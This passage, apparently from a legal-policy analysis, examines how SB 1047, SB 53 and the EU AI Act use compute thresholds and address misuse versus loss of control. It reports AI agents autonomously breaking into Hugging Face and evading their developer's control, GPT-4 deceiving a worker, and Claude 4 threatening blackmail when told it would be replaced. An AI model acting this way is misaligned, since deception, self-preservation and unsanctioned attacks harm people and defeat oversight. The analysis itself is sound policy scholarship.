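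The March version made the distinction almost explicit. As the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, a developer could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" would use hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The separate ban on releasing a dangerous model mentioned only an individual. The drafters apparently thought the model itself might cause harm during training, but that after release the harm would come from people using it. The June amendments removed the ban on training, and with it the clearest reference to loss of control, but kept the other duties that applied before training.

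The protocol also had to address whether a model could be used to modify itself or other models, or to create another covered model, in ways that might lead to critical harm. This requirement again fits loss of control better than ordinary misuse, though a person could be directing the model.

Reportable incidents under SB 1047 included the theft or malicious use of a model, a critical failure of controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but no one had to have been hurt.

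Two years later, Wiener said that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His claim is plausible, more clearly so for reporting than for prevention. OpenAI's agents did something nobody had requested, and the controls around them failed. If the models were above the thresholds, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had nothing to report, though it could still have disputed whether the episode raised the risk of harm on the scale of $500 million. The duties before release might not have applied, because OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the duties before training would have.

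The bill's audit and liability provisions are weaker evidence of which danger it was aimed at. The auditor would have checked whether the company met its duties, whatever risk they addressed. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, but only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These limits, about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, would have been the same whether the model helped terrorists or acted outside human control.

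The bill would also have given the attorney general some information about who was training which models, because developers would have had to submit their protocols before training began. But it required much more than disclosure, so informing the state can't have been its main purpose.

### Why the shutdown duty fits loss of control

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. A company rarely needs one to stop misuse, because if it catches a customer planning a cyberattack, it can close that account and block similar requests while leaving the service running for everyone else. If the model itself is behaving dangerously, there may be no account to close. During training a model has no customers, so the power to stop a training run guards mainly against what the model might do, or against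 a thief who has broken in.

The duty would also have done nothing about misuse of copies that other people held, although a terrorist would naturally prefer a downloaded copy. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' document, explains that developers who had released a model's weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. Wiener and the Assembly committee narrowed the definition to reassure open-source developers, who feared having to build a "kill switch" into software they gave away.

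The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the duty the same way. It described the requirement as shutdown capabilities for "rogue models" and the amended bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a "loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

A full shutdown could sometimes help against misuse. It might be the quickest remedy if a trick for defeating a chatbot's safeguards spread online overnight. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources, and Wiener justified the rules for those operators as protection against "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries".

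The shutdown duty also had a gap in the most serious case of loss of control. If a model copied itself to a stranger's computer, the developer would no longer control that copy, so the definition of a full shutdown would not have included it. The duty was better suited to stopping a model before it escaped.

### What supporters and opponents thought the threshold was for

Wiener explained the 10^26 threshold to the Senate committee. The largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, and tests suggested that they showed "warning signs" but did not yet have hazardous capabilities. A model above 10^26 would be larger than any that companies had trained, and without testing nobody could rule out that it was dangerous. He treated the threshold as the point at which developers should start looking for danger, without claiming that models became dangerous there.

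He didn't single out a risk in his explanation, and his allies emphasized different ones. Kagan talked about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and argued that making such acts illegal would not deter a terrorist organization. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, quoted METR's warning that developers now needed to check whether new models could "replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm". The Senate committee described the bill's central focus as the potential for harm "in the hands of malicious actors". Two months later, the Assembly committee wrote about loss of control.

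The legislature's findings are closer to the Senate committee's reading. They mention weapons of mass destruction and "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities", and refer to control only in the opening condition that AI might not be "properly subject to human controls". The final bill's nine-member oversight board was more balanced, with separate seats for experts in CBRN weapons, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety. These seats roughly match the three specific categories of critical harm.

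Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers as "imagined threats of machines run amok" and thought that special treatment for the largest models would entrench the companies that already had them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's definition was both too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk, when smaller models could be much riskier than large ones.

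Some opponents assumed that the bill was about misuse. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that the startup investor Y Combinator argued that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools". Andreessen Horowitz similarly noted that the law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. This argument may work against the weapons category, but it has little force against the category for crimes by unsupervised models. If a model does damage that nobody intended, there is no abuser, so the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible.

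### Newsom's argument for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. His objection was to the threshold. Written out as steps, with the fourth left implicit in the message, it runs:

1. The bill's safeguards apply only to the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as those models, or more so.
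3. The bill may therefore leave some of the most dangerous models without safeguards.
4. If the state regulates the largest models, people may assume that it has the dangerous ones under control.

Therefore, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of the large systems it covered, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of San Jose, also welcomed the veto. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she called for a framework based on empirical data.

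The first step is true of nearly all the bill's duties. The second is a prediction, and Newsom gave no example to support it. It depends on evidence about small models, which is part of the wider question of whether compute tracks risk. The fourth is a guess about public opinion. Even if every step is right, the argument supports adding a rule for small models at least as well as it supports having no rule for large ones.

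Wiener replied that Newsom was criticizing the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. This is a weak answer, because a size threshold can both miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. His better point was that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He had also told the Senate committee in the spring that the bill would not address all of AI's risks, so he had not promised the complete protection that Newsom thought the public might assume it gave.

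Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence. Newsom was partly right, since nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. But Wiener defended the number on the grounds that models trained with that much compute did not yet exist and developers should test them, and legislators writing such a rule can't wait to measure the models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. If he was right, covering a harmless large model would have burdened its developer less than Newsom's veto message implied.

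Supporters could also point to the agency's power to update the compute threshold. The agency could lower it to cover large models that took fewer operations to train, but it could not reach small models because the $100 million floor was fixed. Wiener had meant the floor to satisfy critics who worried about startups, but it made the governor's concern about small models harder to answer. The agency was also supposed to consider how much compute had gone into *covered* models that proved likely to cause critical harm, so evidence about smaller models would have had to come from the scientific literature or public comments. The bill did protect employees who reported a dangerous model below the threshold, but it required no safeguards on the model itself.

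Newsom's argument is strongest against the bill as a defense against biological weapons. The large protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, which would cost only $600,000 at a dollar per 10^18 operations. SB 1047 had no counterpart to the lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. Even the February clause about similar performance would probably have missed such a model, because it compared general ability. The bill would still have covered the largest chatbots, but not most specialized biological design tools.

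The argument is weaker against the category covering crimes by unsupervised models, because an agent that evades its developer and does great damage over many steps probably needs broad abilities, which specialized models lack. Newsom's suggestion that regulators look at where a system is deployed is also least useful for this category, because a model can get out of control in a laboratory before anyone deploys it.

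## “Catastrophic risk” in California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an advisory working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener drew on the report to expand his pending bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

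SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops most of the safeguards that SB 1047 attached to it. It doesn't require developers to hire auditors, to be able to shut a model down, or to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency and reporting, which are meant to achieve similar goals. SB 53 also renames the danger it targets, from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk", and defines it with more emphasis on loss of control.

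### Two tiers of developer

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the "large" category by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales.

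| Duty | Any frontier developer | Extra duty for a large one | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | The public |
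| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| Risk from internal use | None | Send summaries of any assessments, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees | Provide an anonymous internal channel | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

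The count of operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so Meta would cross the 10^26 threshold if it put more than 6.2 × 10^25 further operations into it. It is less clear whether the law covers a company that modifies somebody else's model. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for such companies, whereas SB 53 requires a frontier developer to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. A startup that put 7 × 10^25 operations into Llama would have a model above 10^26, but it could argue that it had not used that much computing power itself.

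As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross SB 53's compute threshold. Lower training costs won't exempt them, because SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's $100 million cost test. The revenue test exempts most of them from the heavier duties.

The revenue test also determines who can be fined, because the statute's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the penalty section does not cover it.

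The gap matters most for a lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell. Suppose it trains a model with 10^27 operations and uses it only to help build the next one. The lab needs no framework, need not send the state risk summaries, and need not write a transparency report because it releases nothing. Unless a critical safety incident occurs, the state may never learn about the model. Drafters concerned only with loss of control would have had little reason to exempt such a lab, because its lack of revenue does not make its model easier to control.

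### Expert help with a weapon

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
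- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list is closed, whereas SB 1047's ended with a category for other grave harms. A model that caused a financial crash without committing a listed crime or evading control would therefore fall outside SB 53's definition. The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If agents stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, $2 billion in total, the developer could argue that these were 2,000 separate incidents. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

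The weapons part of the definition covers misuse, because it concerns help that a model gives to someone else. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion can therefore apply when the information is in a public textbook, but not when the only other source is a rival developer's chatbot.

The exclusion fits the California report's advice to consider "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, gives an example: a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user in making one.

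"Expert-level" also seems to be a stricter test than the one in Executive Order 14110, which was whether a model substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts. A chatbot that saved a beginner months of reading might lower that barrier without giving the kind of help an expert could.

The committee justified all three categories by arguing that each describes something that used to require expert knowledge. That argument fits weapons and hacking, but not evading a developer's control, which was never a field of human expertise. A few lines later, the committee argued more convincingly that models can act with little or no human prompting, so they may commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not.

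### Cyberattacks with and without a supervisor

In the part of the definition that covers cyberattacks and crimes, the phrase about human oversight comes before both, so it appears to apply to both. If so, a cyberattack that a person directs might fall outside the definition, and this part would be more about autonomy than hacking. Four versions of the same attack, each doing $2 billion of damage to a power grid, test this reading.

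| What happens | SB 1047's cyber category | SB 53's limb on unsupervised conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a hacker precise instructions, and the hacker carries them out | Covered | Not covered, because the model itself attacks nothing |
| An agent attacks while the hacker watches and approves each step | Covered | Probably not covered |
| The hacker gives an agent the target and goes to bed | Covered | Probably covered |
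| An agent attacks without anyone having told it to | Covered | Covered |

The reading is mostly right, but SB 53 excludes only attacks that a person supervises, not every attack that a person orders. If a hacker sets an agent to attack a chosen target and then goes to bed, the attack is misuse, but nobody is overseeing the agent when it strikes. The provision is therefore about autonomy, and it covers some misuse as well as loss of control.

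A hacker who approves each step of an attack is intervening in the plainest sense, and the limb doesn't require the supervisor to be honest. One could object that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful" because the word implies a check on bad behavior, and on that reading the limb would cover the attack.

The objection has better support outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in a sentence about malicious uses and malfunctions. The committee gave the example of a model writing malicious code, which once required a skilled computer scientist. Both passages suggest that legislators thought they were covering ordinary cyber misuse. But the definition they passed leaves out much of that misuse, and a court would start from the definition.

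The provision on evading control applies only when the model itself does the evading. It doesn't cover a user who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, even though the developer has lost some control. A large developer could therefore meet SB 53's minimum without assessing how much its model helps human hackers.

SB 53's wording is closest to SB 1047's category for serious crimes by models under limited human oversight, and the drafters seem to have moved cyberattacks into that category. They doubled the minimum damage to $1 billion but dropped the requirement that the target be critical infrastructure. A model's unsupervised attack on a software company can now fall under the definition if the potential damage is large enough.

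### Evading control

The clause on evading control is the shortest of the three and, apart from the required scale of harm, the least restricted. It does not require a crime or deception, whereas the executive order's example covered only models that evaded control by deception or obfuscation. It also applies if a model evades its user's control but remains under its developer's.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their conduct fit two parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without supervision and escaped their developer's control. State officials did not think the attack was serious enough to require an incident report. But a catastrophic *risk* concerns what could foreseeably happen, and a large developer's framework must address such risks before anyone is hurt. After July 2026, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that a more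 damaging escape was unforeseeable.

This list gives more weight to autonomous models than any other legal list of dangers so far. The committee's background discussion supports that emphasis with two examples. In one test, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a puzzle meant to block bots. In the other, researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated an intent to blackmail him. The committee acknowledged that these were research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk.

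The committee also borrowed a classification from the *International AI Safety Report*, which divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. SB 53's findings leave out the systemic category. In the report, that category includes lost jobs, market concentration and privacy, and it differs from "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act.

### What the public learns and what the state learns

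SB 53 mostly requires companies to produce documents, and the public can read the frameworks and the release reports. In his press release, Senator Scott Wiener contrasted this with the EU AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. The California report compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI developers also know more about their products than anyone else, so the report argued that policymakers and outside experts should have that information too.

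Public documents also make it easier for outsiders to bring complaints. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI denied the accusation.

Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees go only to officials and are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting in January 2027, the public will get anonymized annual summaries of incidents and employee reports.

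Officials still learn less about who is training what than they would have under Executive Order 14110. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report training runs they plan or start, the computing clusters they have, or who holds a model's weights. Officials may therefore first hear of a model trained with 10^27 operations when the company releases it. SB 53 does give the government more information about how the largest companies say they manage danger.

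The duties on internal use are the best evidence that loss of control was among the law's targets. A large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The committee explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and quoted the California report on models that learn to use deception to achieve their objectives. The wording about circumventing oversight plainly concerns the model's own behavior, although thieves and employees could also misuse an unreleased model.

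These duties are light, however. According to the committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards, so developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The main check on this is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

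Whistleblower protection gives officials another way to learn what a company has not disclosed. A covered employee can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. This part of the statute defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, so an employee of a frontier developer can also report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

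But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that this excludes thousands of staff, along with freelancers and board members. A network engineer who noticed an agent sending strange traffic would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

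In the findings, the legislature said it intended "to create more transparency", but acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 contains no general duty to take that care.

### How the bill narrowed before it passed

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have given the state more information and more power. By the committee's account, Wiener made the following changes, among others, to answer opponents:

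- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill's scope.
- Risk assessments for internal use became confidential.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident now required actual harm.
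- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.

The change to critical safety incidents reduced what officials would learn about loss of control more than any other change. The reporting rule usually applies only after someone is hurt. Yet the committee still described the reporting system as a way to catch potential harms before they became catastrophes, and the findings describe it as helping the government respond when threatening capabilities emerge. Wiener's press release gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident, without mentioning injury. If the rule were that broad, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

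The whistleblower provisions may retain some broader wording from an earlier draft. Under them, stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, whereas the main reporting rule requires death or bodily injury.

In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. This history makes the law's duties harder to use as evidence of its purpose. Because the final duties reflect what a majority would accept after bargaining, the drafts are a better guide to what worried the bill's author, Wiener. They suggest that he wanted officials to hear about loss of control earlier than the law now requires.

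### What the annual review is meant to track

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer. The law states the purpose of the 10^26 threshold most clearly in its instructions for this review, which require the department to consider whether to update "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The threshold is therefore a test of how advanced a model is rather than how dangerous it is.

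Those two aims can require opposite changes to the threshold. If the leading companies moved to training runs of 10^28 operations, a threshold that tracked the frontier might rise to 10^27. The law would then no longer cover models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, although they could help with a weapon as well as before. If a company instead found a way to build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, a threshold that tracked danger would have to fall. The committee noted that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm.

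The legislature seems to have accepted the conflict. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and it left that problem to later legislation.

The California report had warned against relying on a single threshold for every purpose. It advised lawmakers to provide ways to change the metric as well as the number, and pointed to the alternative criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. The committee thought California's review could lead to criteria based on capabilities. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust, by regulation, which developers it covered.

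The criteria for the review also favor compute. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders can't easily estimate it unless the company publishes the number of parameters and training tokens. The department must also consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards. With a classified benchmark like the one in Executive Order 14409, companies would struggle to tell in advance whether the law applied, and outsiders would struggle to verify the result.

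### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to SB 53. New York's legislature approved it first, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine described the two measures as similar. At the time, Winshell compared SB 53 unfavorably with the RAISE Act and thought California had traded away safety and liability provisions. New York has since enacted its law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as stricter than California's and reports that OpenAI backed both.

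SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to The Next Web, Congress was deadlocked on the issue in August 2026 while the Trump administration tried to stop states from acting alone. Moses still treated SB 53 as operative in November. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 doesn't seem to be such a rule, because it deals with access to models before release.

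### Proposed changes after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, mainly because it doesn't depend on injury. Incident reporting under SB 53 also covers unreleased models, and the reporting form has to state whether an incident involved internal use. But the proposal would still help with a model partway through training, which may not yet have used enough compute to count as a frontier model.

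The request came in the last days of the legislative session and apparently did not become law. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the gap in September, his spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). LAist's article of the same title (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. California also adopted standards for independent audits of AI technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".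 None of these measures appears to have changed the 10^26 threshold.

### The suit against OpenAI

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and no such suit appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state sued OpenAI in November under unfair-competition and nuisance law, but the opening allegations don't invoke SB 53.

SB 53 could still affect the case indirectly. California's unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, namely making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failing to comply with a published framework. To rely on these provisions, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's statements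 were about catastrophic risk and that the policies were part of its published framework.

Plaintiffs have practical reasons to sue under the older laws. SB 53 expressly preserves other legal remedies, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The state's position that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report also rules out the simplest claim under SB 53.

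Private groups have taken a similar approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations that could not have sought SB 53's penalties sued five AI companies over loss-of-control incidents and the risk of worse ones.

SB 53 gives the state little information about incidents in which nobody is hurt, as the state's investigation of OpenAI has shown. The attorney general served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI replied with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, but withheld details of the full set of incidents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If SB 53 had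 required reports on loss of control without injury, OpenAI would have had to give the state many of those details within 15 days of discovering each incident.

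## Where the numbers 10^25 and 10^26 came from

None of these laws contains a calculation to support its compute threshold. The evidence for why the Americans chose 10^26 and the Europeans chose 10^25 comes from earlier proposals, leaked drafts and what officials told journalists.

### An example in an appendix

The number 10^26 was in print three months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Anderljung and colleagues, whose list of dangerous capabilities closely resembles the order's, discussed how a regulator might define frontier AI in an appendix. They suggested that one simple approach would be to assume that any foundation model above some amount of training compute, such as 10^26, could have dangerous capabilities. They stopped short of endorsing it because nobody could reliably predict what a planned model would be able to do.

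Later in the appendix, they proposed using the same number as an exemption threshold. Every model below "(say) 1E26 FLOP" would be exempt, so that small companies and academics would know for certain that the rules didn't apply to them. A footnote estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. Senator Wiener later used $100 million as the cost test in SB 1047.

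The appendix doesn't explain why the example was 10^26 and not 10^25 or 10^27, but two of its premises point to a number in that region:

1. No broadly capable model seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities yet.
2. More compute made such capabilities likelier, but nobody could predict when a particular one would appear.

The models needing attention were therefore those larger than any in existence. OpenAI had released GPT-4, probably the largest existing model, in March 2023 without publishing its training compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of compute thresholds, cites an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25, and the next power of ten above that is 10^26.

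Some contributors wanted to leave danger out of the definition and regulate any development that pushed the frontier, such as models trained with more compute than those already deployed. A regulator could apply that test without judging what a model might do. The paper kept danger in its definition, but a threshold of 10^26 would have fit either definition.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested another threshold, starting at the amount of compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2. That would have covered the best models already on sale. The order's threshold excluded them, much as the White House's voluntary commitments had in July, which applied only to models more powerful than any yet released.

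### What American officials have said

Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, says he and his colleagues cared about computing power because of the scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he says a 2020 paper on these laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, followed by OpenAI's GPT-3, convinced him that computing power was "the fulcrum". He was talking mainly about export controls on chips and competition with China. His account explains why the White House would think of AI in terms of operations, but not the choice of 10^26.

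In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its permanent reporting rule. It wrote in the Federal Register that few if any models in use had crossed the model threshold, and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. Because the estimate covers both thresholds, it doesn't show how many companies had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The department gave the estimate to show that the rule would spare small businesses.

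The department could also have changed the number, since the order required it to update the technical conditions. It proposed raising the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but kept 10^26 and offered no analysis of what models could do at that level. It expected more companies to cross the threshold as AI advanced, and suggested that later updates might limit how many. A lower threshold would cover more companies, so the department seems to have expected the threshold to rise.

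That month, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that people who had written such rules regarded the number as an imperfect way to separate the best systems of the day from the next generation. The article added that some lawmakers and safety advocates thought it signalled a level of computing power that might help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who fears bioterrorism may well worry most about the next generation of models, but only the first helps explain the choice of 10^26.

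In a letter to Andreessen Horowitz quoted by ABC News, Wiener defended the number as "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. By July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called 10^26 a standard for additional scrutiny. The number had gained authority from repetition, though nobody had published new evidence for it.

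### How the EU settled on 10^25

The EU began considering compute as a criterion late in its negotiations, which had started from a proposal that barely mentioned general-purpose models. In October 2023, Google (2023) told European policymakers that thresholds based on compute, training data or numbers of users were unsuitable, so such criteria were under discussion by then. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, and on 5 November it presented a draft with stricter duties for the "most powerful" models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that a debate followed over how to identify these models.

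France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The European Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November to keep the dispute from blocking the whole Act, according to *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). A later version, the Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), leaked in December. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

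The negotiators provisionally settled the matter during a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* said the result was close to the Commission's compromise. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document that contained the same number.

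According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written shortly after the deal, the debate over the threshold ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before ending at 10^25. At 2024 prices, training a model with 10^21 operations would cost about $1,000, and one with 10^26 about $100 million. So wide a range suggests that negotiators lacked evidence of where danger begins, although it may include outside suggestions that no government supported. The drafts from the final stage all seem to have used 10^25, and Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* noted at the time that this was lower than the American threshold.

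The leaked draft already listed most of the dangers now in recital 110, from weapons to discrimination. The number appeared in the presumption about capabilities and wasn't tied to any of those dangers. The draft defined these capabilities, as the Act now does, by comparison with the most advanced models. It would also have required providers above the threshold to report their energy consumption, and a count of operations was an obvious trigger for that duty, at least. Article 55 doesn't contain it.

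After the deal, Commission officials told journalists that 10^25 was an initial threshold, meant to capture the current generation of frontier models, and that they would combine it with other benchmarks over time. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, they also said that the negotiators had not discussed which existing models it would cover. These statements are hard to reconcile, because choosing a number to capture the current generation seems to require having some of those models in mind.

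Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, counted GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, wanted to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He believed that models of that size already posed systemic risks, including malware and biochemical terrorism. He also wanted to prohibit companies from publishing the weights of highly capable models, with a threshold of around 10^23.

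The Future Society also called for stricter rules at 10^24 in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). It estimated that even the Parliament's heaviest proposed duties would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Hacker relied on this analysis to argue that European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety measures. France and Germany were trying to protect those companies, which may help explain why a lower threshold had little chance of being adopted.

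### The reasoning in recital 111

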